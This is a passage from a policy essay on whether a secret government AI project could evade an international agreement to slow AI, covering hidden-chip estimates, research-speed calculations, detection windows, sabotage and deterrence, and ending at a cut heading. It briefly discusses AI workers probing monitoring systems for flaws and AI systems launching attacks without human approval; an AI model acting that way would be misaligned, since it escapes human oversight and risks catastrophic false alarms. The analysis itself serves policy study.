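Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation and found that the loop could not yet sustain itself without more chips. Each one-point rise in an index of AI capability would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. The recent gain was about 9 percent, even if they accepted Anthropic employees' generous reports of how much AI helps them. They think the effect is getting stronger, so their result may not hold for long.

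### A project with few chips

Nearly all this work describes leading laboratories. A secret project would have fewer chips to divide between running AI researchers and testing their ideas. These uses already compete for chips inside companies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

A secret project with a tenth of a leading laboratory's chips could run a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments. In the production function, cutting both K and L to a tenth also cuts Y to a tenth, whatever the value of ρ. Forethought's simulated company, with 900 times its old research labour, would work about 30 times as fast as before automation if ρ is 0, 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 5 times as fast if ρ is −0.4. The secret project would work at about three times the company's old speed, the same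 speed or half that speed, respectively. If ρ is −0.2, the project's maximum speed would be 3.2 times the company's old speed, instead of 32 times.

Limits on parallel research would reduce this disadvantage. If a leading laboratory has more AI researchers than it can coordinate, some of its extra chips are wasted. For example, if research speed grows only with the square root of effort, a project with a tenth of the laboratory's effort still moves at about a third of its speed.

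Advances that depend on scale would increase the project's disadvantage, because it could neither test them properly nor use them fully. If large experiments are essential, the project would also have to choose between working on small models, with enough chips to run many experiments close to their size, and trying to match its rivals' largest models, with few chips left for experiments.

A shortage of chips therefore seems unlikely to prevent the early gains at a leading laboratory, but it could easily prevent them at a project with a tenth as many chips. Even at half the speed of a laboratory before the agreement, the project might still pull ahead if its rivals had stopped their own AI research to comply. But unless it found methods that work well in small training runs, its lead would probably grow steadily rather than at an accelerating rate.

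## How much computing power could be hidden, and how fast would it go?

A secret project with a tenth of a leading laboratory's chips would struggle to keep its progress accelerating, and a government hiding chips from inspectors would probably have much less than that. The most detailed public estimate of how much it could hide is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down.

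The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released the scenario in July 2026 and calls its proposal Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029, when superintelligence is about a year away, and delay superintelligence until 2040. They jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies must publish their AI research, and their models may improve only up to a ceiling that the two governments raise together. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's new data centres. Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and the group puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox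 (2026), who published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the plan.

### An estimate for 2029

The AI Futures Project estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States enforces the deal competently.

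In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The central estimate was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In the part of the scenario that follows a secret Chinese project, the project has only about 500,000, or 0.25 percent of the world's stock.

The percentages are small because most AI chips are in places that are hard to hide. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could easily declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains that investigators could trace most of the rest through chip companies' sales records.

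The same post says the United States could be confident of finding at least 98.5 percent of China's chips, but this is a mistake, because the estimate is a share of the world's compute. China had about 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, going by Epoch AI's figures. If that were still true in 2029, hiding 1.4 percent of the world's compute would mean hiding about 15 percent of China's. Even the 500,000 chips in the scenario would be nearly 3 percent of China's total.

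The group is not very confident in these numbers. In *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, Larsen (2026) says that many team members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing and that they remain substantially uncertain.

### Missing chips and smuggled chips

Two independent counts give larger shares, though neither measures quite the same thing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Public sources link 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to owners in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could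 be hiding.

The other count covers chips that reached China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's AI compute. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It guessed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the total, but thought the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. This method gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold, and gave about 700,000. An earlier estimate by the analyst Aqib Zakaria was lower, at 452,000,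 but well within Epoch AI's range.

Later evidence also points to smuggling on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In September 2026, the research group C4ADS described China's ability to get restricted chips as sustained and adaptive.

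| What the figure covers | H100-equivalents or chips | Share of the world's stock at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute China could hide from a 2029 agreement | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1 to 1.4 percent |
| The secret project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25 percent |
| Chips that investigators might be unable to trace | About 1 million | About 5 percent |
| Compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 3 percent (1.3 to 7 percent) |

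Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden. Selling them is legal inside China, and many may be in ordinary data centres that inspectors would visit under an agreement. The million untraced chips are those that public records don't account for, and intelligence agencies could trace some of them. The chips probably have many owners.

Still, the smuggling record is a reason to take the top of the AI Futures Project's range seriously. Private traders smuggled about 3 percent of the world's AI compute past American controls, and a government with a year to prepare might do better. The group's estimate depends on competent American enforcement. If the United States enforced an agreement no better than its export ban, China could probably hide more than 1.4 percent.

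### Finding the buildings

Inspectors can also look for the sites where the chips run. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide it. Smaller data centres are much harder to detect. If a government is hiding its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

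The scenario's 500,000 H100-equivalents would therefore fill five sites at the top of that range or 50 at the bottom. With chips like the H100, they would draw about 500 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If inspectors had only a 5 percent chance of finding each of 50 sites, independently of the others, their chance of finding at least one would be

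1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also say the effects of active concealment are very uncertain. Some proposed agreements would be much stricter than satellites could enforce. One of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require monitoring clusters with as few as 16 H100 chips.

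### How fast would it go?

About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents are doing AI research. The secret project's 500,000 are 0.5 percent of that half. Nobody has measured how research speed changes when compute falls this far, but a common simplification is that it goes with the square root of compute. If c is the project's share of its rivals' research compute, its pace compared with theirs is

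√c = √0.005 ≈ 0.07

The project would move at about 7 percent of its rivals' pace, so it would take about 14 years to do what they could do in one.

This calculation treats the rivals as a single group, which is reasonable if they all publish their research. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, comparing the project with one company makes more sense. Five equal companies would each have 20 million H100-equivalents for research, and the project would have 2.5 percent as many. Its pace would be √0.025, or about 16 percent, of one company's, so it would need about six years to do a year of that company's work.

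The square root may understate how much a small project would be slowed. Larsen reports the group's best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent range from 3.5 to 8. The square root gives a slowdown of 3.2 times, below that range. A small project is also short of chips for training its models, not just for research. The table extends the sixfold estimate to larger cuts and compares the results.

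| Project's share of its rivals' research compute | Time for one year's work, if pace goes with the square root | If each tenfold cut makes research six times slower | If pace is proportional to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 14 years | 62 years | 200 years |
| 1.5 percent | 8 years | 26 years | 67 years |
| 2.5 percent | 6 years | 18 years | 40 years |

The cases in the table vary enormously, but even the fastest is slow. One reader of the scenario asked why a secret project would need more than ten years to do a year's work. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the secret project would have very little of it.

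The project would also fall further behind in compute every year. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track nearly all new chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that produce them. A hidden stock then could not grow, and another reader of the scenario suggested that most of its chips would fail after about five years. The total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If declared research compute only doubled every year, the project's share would fall from 0.5 percent to less than 0.02 percent in five years.

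### If rivals hold back

A slow project can still take the lead if everyone else is slower. Suppose an agreement stops all AI research except one secret project. At 7 percent of the pace before the agreement, that project would make about 0.7 years' worth of progress in ten years, all of it beyond what its rivals had. At 16 percent, it would make 1.6 years' worth.

Plan A lets some research continue, which makes it harder for a secret project to take the lead. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This spreads a year's work over about eleven years, so permitted research averages about 9 percent of its racing pace. A secret project moving at 7 percent of the racing pace would slowly fall behind, while one moving at 16 percent would reach superintelligence around 2035, five years before anyone else. This comparison is crude because permitted research would not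 move at a steady speed. The plan includes a long pause in the later 2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and even a slow project would gain ground then.

The evidence about hidden compute is consistent with both possibilities. The difference between 7 and 16 percent comes from a fivefold difference in the project's share of research compute, and the top of the AI Futures Project's range for hidden compute is 14 times the bottom.

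Stricter agreements have a similar problem. Some readers of Plan A would prefer to destroy the chip factories and halt AI for decades. A member of the AI Futures Project replied to one of them that a secret project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a significant one in a world without other advanced AI. By 2040, the project might have made its software 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from fully automating AI research. The reader put the odds that spies would discover such a project at over 70 percent and said other governments would then bomb it. The AI Futures Project member didn't think it was obvious who was right.

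A halt therefore makes a given amount of hidden compute more valuable, but it also makes violations easier to recognise. In the earlier formula, a halt raises both G, the gain from cheating, and q, the chance that rivals catch the cheater in time.

### If discoveries leak

The calculation so far assumes that the secret project makes all its own discoveries. Under Plan A, it could read about nearly everyone else's, because companies would have to publish how they train their models. Plan A requires this openness so that governments and outside researchers can see what companies are doing, and accepts that a secret project would benefit too.

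More efficient algorithms let the same chips do more work. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies regularly find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. If the secret project found one of each, its software would be 24 times as efficient (1.2 × 2 × 10), and its 500,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of 12 million.

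The project gains on its rivals only by using algorithms that they have agreed not to use. If they used the same algorithms, they would also become 24 times as efficient. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A would produce a growing supply of such algorithms. Companies could go on researching new algorithms but would need permission to use them, so a violator could gain a large advantage almost at once by using all the forbidden ones. In the example, the project would have the equivalent of 12 percent of its rivals' research compute instead of 0.5 percent. If pace grows with the square root of compute, the project would move at about 35 percent of their old pace, and work that used to take them a year would take it less than three years.

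That is close to the worst case, because many discoveries would help a small project less than a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gain from better algorithms appeared only in large training runs. Other advances, such as large collections of training exercises or software designed for a particular kind of chip, are hard to copy from a published paper.

To limit what can leak, the plan also aims for most permitted progress to come from adding chips, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. The initial hope was that compulsory publication would help, since companies have less reason to invest in discoveries they cannot keep to themselves. But in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author of the plan, had since said that it would have to rely mainly on regulation for this.

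A secret project could save even more time by stealing a finished model. It would then start with the most capable AI the agreement allowed and would need chips only to run and improve it. Larsen lists such theft as an open problem. In the scenario, the governments become confident that they can prevent it by January 2030 and let companies resume training larger models. Otherwise, he says, they could stay paused, but they would eventually have to agree on whether theft was possible. He also wants better ways to limit how much a project could learn by training its own model on the answers of a stronger one.

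### If the agreement comes late

The secret project in the scenario needs 14 years because a year's work was left when the deal began. A later deal would leave less work. If the leading companies were three months from superintelligence, a project moving at 7 percent of their pace would need about three and a half years. If they were one month away, it would need 14 months. At 16 percent, these times would fall to about 19 and 6 months.

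These figures assume the project starts level with the leading companies, which is also more likely if the agreement comes late. Once AI can do the research itself, anyone with a copy of a model that is good enough can use it to do the work of a research staff.

Members of the group behind Plan A say that secret projects are much more worrying if an agreement begins deep into an intelligence explosion. They think the prospects are very good if it begins a year before AI can do all the programming in AI research, and better still if it begins well before that. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The scenario's deal comes in 2029. If he is right, a real agreement that year would be late, and the 14-year figure would be much too reassuring.

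### Closer to a radar or a germ plant?

The Krasnoyarsk radar escaped notice for a while mainly because nobody was looking for it there. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is also large, but governments enforcing an AI agreement would be looking for it everywhere. They would also have chip sales records to work from, whereas American analysts had no comparable list that could have shown a Soviet radar was unaccounted for.

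An AI site with a few thousand chips would be inconspicuous, like the Soviet germ weapons plants, but much less useful. A small germ weapons plant can make enough anthrax to kill a great many people. An AI project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have 0.01 percent of its rivals' research compute in the scenario. Assuming the pace of research scales with the square root of compute, the project would move at 1 percent of their pace. To go much faster, it would need more chips, which would make it easier to find.

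A defector exposed the size of the Soviet programme, but an AI project that used AI systems to do its research might have very few employees who could defect. The finished model would also be easier to use than a radar or a germ weapon, because it could be copied onto other chips, including the declared ones in the violator's data centres. A government could therefore develop a model on a small hidden cluster and then run it on a huge one. Running it there would be a breakout, and rivals might see it happening.

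The comparison with the radar will also weaken as better algorithms and chips reduce the number of chips a dangerous AI needs. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement between governments that distrust each other could work, because anyone might be hiding a few such computers. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability fell tenfold, a project that had needed 500,000 H100-equivalents could manage with 50,000, and Koopmanschap and Barten already cannot rule out a single hidden site of that size.

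## Would rivals have time to notice and respond?

Other governments would probably have years to discover a project that used only a small stock of hidden chips, but they might have only weeks if the same project ran on every AI chip in its country. The time they have also depends on when a government cheats, because chips can keep accumulating while an agreement is in force.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a leading country and a follower whose AI is six months behind. The two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable for three years, while both continue safety research. The danger is that one of them could secretly keep making its AI more capable.

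### How long a paused lead lasts

If the follower cheats, the leader has until the follower catches up to notice and respond, minus the time it needs to restart its own research. In Gan's model, a six-month lead gives 12 months of warning. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's, and at first about four fifths of its progress comes from learning. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn, so the follower's progress slows.

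In the simplest version of the model, learning closes a fixed share d of the remaining gap each month. If u is the ratio of learned progress to the follower's own research when the leader stops, the catch-up time in months is

ln(1 + u) ÷ d

With u at 3.9 and d at about 13 percent, the follower needs about 12 months.

Gan chose the model's inputs to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a halted leader would stay ahead for about a year, so the model is not independent evidence for that figure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give a shorter estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

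### The chance of detection that deters

Each country in Gan's model faces four possible outcomes.

| Outcome for the country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

The payoffs come from a few simple assumptions. A country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and the two sides split control equally unless one breaks out and takes all of it. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

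A country that discovers a breakout in time restarts its own research, and both end up in the race. The cheater then has 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would have had by complying. In the earlier formula, the gain from cheating is G = 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and the loss is L = 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so the required chance of timely detection is

G/(G + L) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32 percent

The required chance of 32 percent is low because Gan values a breakout only a little more highly than compliance. If a government thought a breakout was worth 10, G would be 7.5 and the required chance would be 83 percent. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, so the 32 percent illustrates how the model works and is not an estimate for any real government.

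It also measures only what would make cheating unattractive. A country that cheats anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged the odds, still has a 68 percent chance of succeeding.

### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither country's AI improves, but their data centres keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, as in the earlier estimates for hidden projects. After two years each country has 16 times as many chips and can do research four times as fast. A follower that starts cheating then has the same gap to close as on the first day, but needs much less time to close it.

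Inspectors still need a 32 percent chance of detecting a violation, but they have less time to do it. Gan assumes that they have the same small chance of finding a violation in any month. At the start, they need to average 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months, which gives a 32 percent chance of a finding within the first 12 months. After two years, they need to average 0.067 a month.

Better monitoring costs more. In the example, each country pays 27 times the monthly rate, which is 0.86 at the start and 1.80 after two years. Neither country would pay more than 1.5, the difference in value between mutual restraint and a race.

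| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last column falls to 1.0, the payoff from racing, in month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months long. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the inspections needed would make both countries prefer to race.

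The date moves a great deal when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

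The follower in the last row catches up in 4.4 months, because it depends on its own research and has no slow final stretch. Two countries with equally capable AI are even harder to reassure, since any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. Gan must then ask how large a lead would be decisive. No agreement can hold if six months' worth of progress is enough, but one can hold until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months' worth. The American lead over China is therefore awkward for negotiators, because it makes the bargain unequal but losing it would leave less time to respond.

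### What kind of cheating the model describes

Gan treats the leader as having lost once the follower draws level, but in the same model the leader can recover. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day, and the leader notices nothing and waits out the full three years. The follower overtakes the leader after a year. The leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, less than four months after it restarts. This is because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is in front, and its own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace.

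So the breakout helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower can exploit it before the leader retakes the lead. If only finishing first matters, the follower in this example gains nothing decisive by cheating.

The model also assumes that the follower uses its whole national programme to cheat. A government relying on hidden chips would have much less compute to work with. If it hid 3 or 15 percent of its compute, as in the earlier estimates for China, its own research would run at about 17 or 39 percent of normal speed under the square-root rule. The simple formula above then gives catch-up times of roughly 24 or 18 months instead of 12. Even these are probably too short, because the formula assumes that a project with few chips can learn from the leader as fast as one with many.

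A hidden stock of chips also stops growing if governments track all new chips, so the time available to catch a hidden project need not shrink during a pause. In Gan's model, the available time shrinks because of chips that everyone can see, so the model better fits a government that secretly puts its declared data centres to forbidden use, or openly seizes them for it.

### Restarting the race

In Gan's model, rivals respond by restarting their research. Iklé thought restorative measures like this were a weak deterrent. Under Gan's numbers, though, the threat can deter a modest temptation to cheat, because a cheater who brings the race back loses an agreement worth 1.5 more than the race. Iklé's objection applies fully only if the cheater never valued the agreement much.

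The response also has to restore the balance. If the cheater has already gained an advantage that its rival cannot undo, it loses less by being caught. If a cheater caught halfway through ends up with 2.0 instead of 1.0, L falls to 0.5 and the required chance of detection rises from 32 to 58 percent. If it ends up with 2.5 or more, even certain detection would not deter it.

The rival also has to want to restart. In the basic example it does, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. But those payoffs assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. In the model's own simulations, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. When Gan used these higher risks, the leader preferred to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to race became believable only after six months of safety research had made racing less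 dangerous, and by month 10.4 monitoring was too expensive. Fear of AI gives governments a reason to sign an agreement, but if it is strong enough, it also stops them from answering a violation by racing.

### Sabotage

A rival that doesn't want to race could try to stop the project instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under it, no state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could start with covert operations that degrade a training run and go as far as physical attacks on data centres.

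They argue that rivals would have a motive to sabotage an AI project however it turned out. If its makers lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, and if they kept control, their rivals would be. They think the major AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

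Successful sabotage would deter more than a restart. If it left the cheater with nothing, L in Gan's example would rise to 2.5 and the required chance of detection would fall to 22 percent. But if rivals would attack only half the time and otherwise do nothing, the required chance would double to 44 percent, and the threat of sabotage would deter less than a restart they were certain to make.

Rivals may hesitate to attack a secret AI project even if they find it. The most likely violators have nuclear weapons, and the United States held back from attacking North Korea years before North Korea tested one. A cyberattack is less likely to start a war, but the attacker may need access to the project's computers and may not know afterwards how much damage it has done. An attack could also push the work further into hiding, as Israel's 1981 attack on the Iraqi reactor did with Iraq's nuclear work.

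Sabotage works best against large, known data centres. If a state has spread 500,000 chips evenly over 50 secret sites, a rival that finds and destroys one site eliminates only 2 percent of them. The openness that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would help rivals watch declared sites, but a covert violation may happen elsewhere.

### The open dash

A violator could develop new algorithms or a new model on hidden chips, where the work is slow but hard to see, then move the results to its declared data centres and run them at full speed. Rivals would probably notice this second stage soon after it began, but the violator would be betting that it could finish before they responded effectively. North Korea did something similar when it raced to build a bomb using the reactors it had frozen, though that took almost four years.

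The speed of such a dash depends on the number of declared chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2029, China would have about 18 million H100-equivalents if it kept its present share of the world's compute. That is 36 times as many as the secret project has, which would make research six times as fast under the square-root rule. China would still need more than two years to do what the leading companies could have done in one year if they had raced with all their chips.

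Rivals would have far less time to respond later in the same plan, according to figures from Tom Davidson of Forethought. Plan A holds back software but lets the stock of chips grow. By his reckoning, total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He uses an estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would go 25 times as fast (5²), and in 2040 about 600 times as fast (5⁴). A year's progress would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. Using forbidden algorithms would speed it up further.

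A commenter on Davidson's article objected that some steps take time no matter how many chips there are. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, nobody can learn from that result on the first day. This objection agrees with Trammell's argument about the limits of parallel research, and it is a good reason to doubt that a year's progress could fit into a day. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a year's progress could fit into weeks. Under the gentler square-root rule, a 100-fold increase in compute would shorten a year's work to about five weeks, before allowing for such delays.

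Governments have seldom reacted quickly to violations. The United States did not raise Russia's tests of the 9M729 missile with Moscow until about five years after they began. Missile violations unfolded slowly enough to allow for that delay, but a country that used its declared chips to rush ahead with prohibited AI development in the 2030s might finish before the first diplomatic protest.

### Threatening to destroy the chips

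Plan A proposes making each side's data centres easy for the other to destroy. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and their chips would stop working unless the rival kept sending them permission to run. Davidson sees three weaknesses in this approach.

Rivals would have to detect the violation very quickly, because a delay of days might let the violator finish its dash or copy its new model and algorithms somewhere safe before the attack. The violator might also have millions of AI workers looking for flaws in the monitoring system, which is why Davidson wants AI models everywhere to refuse such work.

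Rivals would then have to destroy the chips just as quickly, against a violator that had prepared for it. The violator could disrupt its rival's forces, fly in troops to defend the data centres and secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in the chips. A third AI power would make this harder. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

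Davidson worries most about whether leaders would choose to destroy a rival's data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, countries don't attack because they expect retaliation. China would likewise be discouraged from destroying American data centres because it would expect to lose its own. It would also end up with less compute relative to the United States. Under the plan, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but if both sides' exposed chips were destroyed, they would be left with the older chips they had kept in storage, and China would have only about a tenth as much.

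The rival would have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because the violator could otherwise soon replace the data centres. By the time of the attack, those factories and robots might make up most of the violator's economy. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could launch the attack without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a single false alarm could then wreck two economies. Gan's model does not capture this danger, because its inspectors never raise a false alarm.

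### Limiting chips, research or both

The obvious alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Davidson leans towards starting this way, though he isn't sure it is safer. Larsen accepts that a version of Plan A could limit AI mainly through compute and thinks this would be easier to enforce. But someone replying in *Additional research for Plan A*, an online discussion of the proposal, objects that software can leak to secret projects. A violator would have better algorithms for a hidden project if software had kept improving, whereas continued chip production would give it a stock of chips for racing ahead openly.

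The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, wants to restrict research as well as large-scale computing. Scher and colleagues set out its proposed agreement, which would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide outside a monitored site.

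An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations, so the rule leaves inspectors plenty of time to find a small unlicensed cluster. A declared data centre with 100,000 of them could reach the limit in about seven hours. A dangerous model would probably take far more computation, but a violator could still train one much faster in a declared data centre than on a small hidden cluster.

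The research ban is meant to keep those limits from becoming obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and a violator could train it without telling anyone. A single discovery can also come without warning, as the transformer did. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that progress is slower for small training runs, so the limits would last longer, though not indefinitely.

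Enforcing a ban on research sounds harder than counting chips. The proposal relies on few people being able to do the work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would allow only approved methods in the monitored training runs, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had broken the ban. If AI systems could do the research, there would be fewer people to interview, and the institute wants AI development to stop before that point.

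A ban on research would leave a violator with fewer forbidden algorithms to use, but it would not stop the violator from racing ahead with the remaining chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not stop open ones. For those, they rely on sanctions and, if necessary, other ways of disrupting the project. They also consider the objection that leaving chips in existence would let a violator break out of the agreement too quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need ten years or more to rebuild.

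They nevertheless chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce it would be enough. The record of weapons agreements gives little reason to count on that political will. Gan's time limit would also apply under this agreement, unless it stopped the number of chips from growing.

### How much uncertainty to accept

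Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar timing problem for decades. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency's core task is the timely detection of missing nuclear material in quantities large enough to matter. An AI agreement would need its own definitions of "timely" and "enough". Inspectors might have a year or more to find tens of thousands of hidden chips, but days to notice that a data centre had changed what it was using its declared chips for.

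Daley argues that a monitoring system gives no warning if it discovers a forbidden training run only after the violator has finished and copied the model. He therefore wants evidence from the chips during training, quick inspections when something looks wrong, and penalties agreed beforehand. Agreed penalties would save time that governments would otherwise spend arguing about what a violation means.

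Daley expects a vicious circle that could also worsen the trade-off between monitoring and spying over time. The inspected country fears spying and limits access, the limits raise doubts about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand still more access. Better AI analysis speeds this up, since it can extract military and commercial secrets from data that seemed harmless. He proposes monitoring designed to reveal only whether the country is complying and to let it check what information it has given away. Nobody has yet shown that this works against a hostile government.

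Daley and Panda both treat the main obstacle as political. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, scientists knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed the conditions that would make this easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be in practice. Panda warns against planning around the worst case. This advice has worked well for weapons, where most undetected violations turned out to be tolerable. It is harder to follow for AI if one missed violation could be decisive.

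Gan's payoffs give a rough idea of how much harder it is to accept an agreement when a country has a greater fear of losing. At the start of the pause, the agreement is worth 1.64 to a country if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the country has a 32 percent chance of catching it and ending up with 1.0, and a 68 percent chance of ending up with 0.6. After subtracting the cost of monitoring, that averages about −0.13. The agreement is then better than a race as long as the country thinks the chance of cheating is below 36 percent. If the inspections are equally good but the country regards being overtaken as a disaster worth −5, it should accept the agreement only if it thinks that chance is below 11 percent.

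A rival could ask for better inspections, but cutting a cheater's chance of success from 68 percent to 10 percent would require inspectors to make findings at a rate of 0.19 a month at the start of the pause. That is more than three times the rate either country in the example would pay for.

Technical work done in advance could reduce that burden. Daley takes as his model the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments used its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI laboratories, chip makers and government agencies should begin similar trials before negotiating positions harden. He also thinks these trials should run in much shorter cycles, because AI changes too fast for a programme that takes decades.

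## Could a secret lead in AI become decisive power?

A government that secretly built a very capable AI system before its rivals could respond would still have to turn it into power over other countries, some of which have nuclear weapons. The usual term for such power, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

An advantage could also be very large without being decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents still worked, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave those rivals at the state's mercy. The fifth premise requires a strategic monopoly, although some governments might cheat even if they expected to gain only subnuclear dominance.

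### The case that it could

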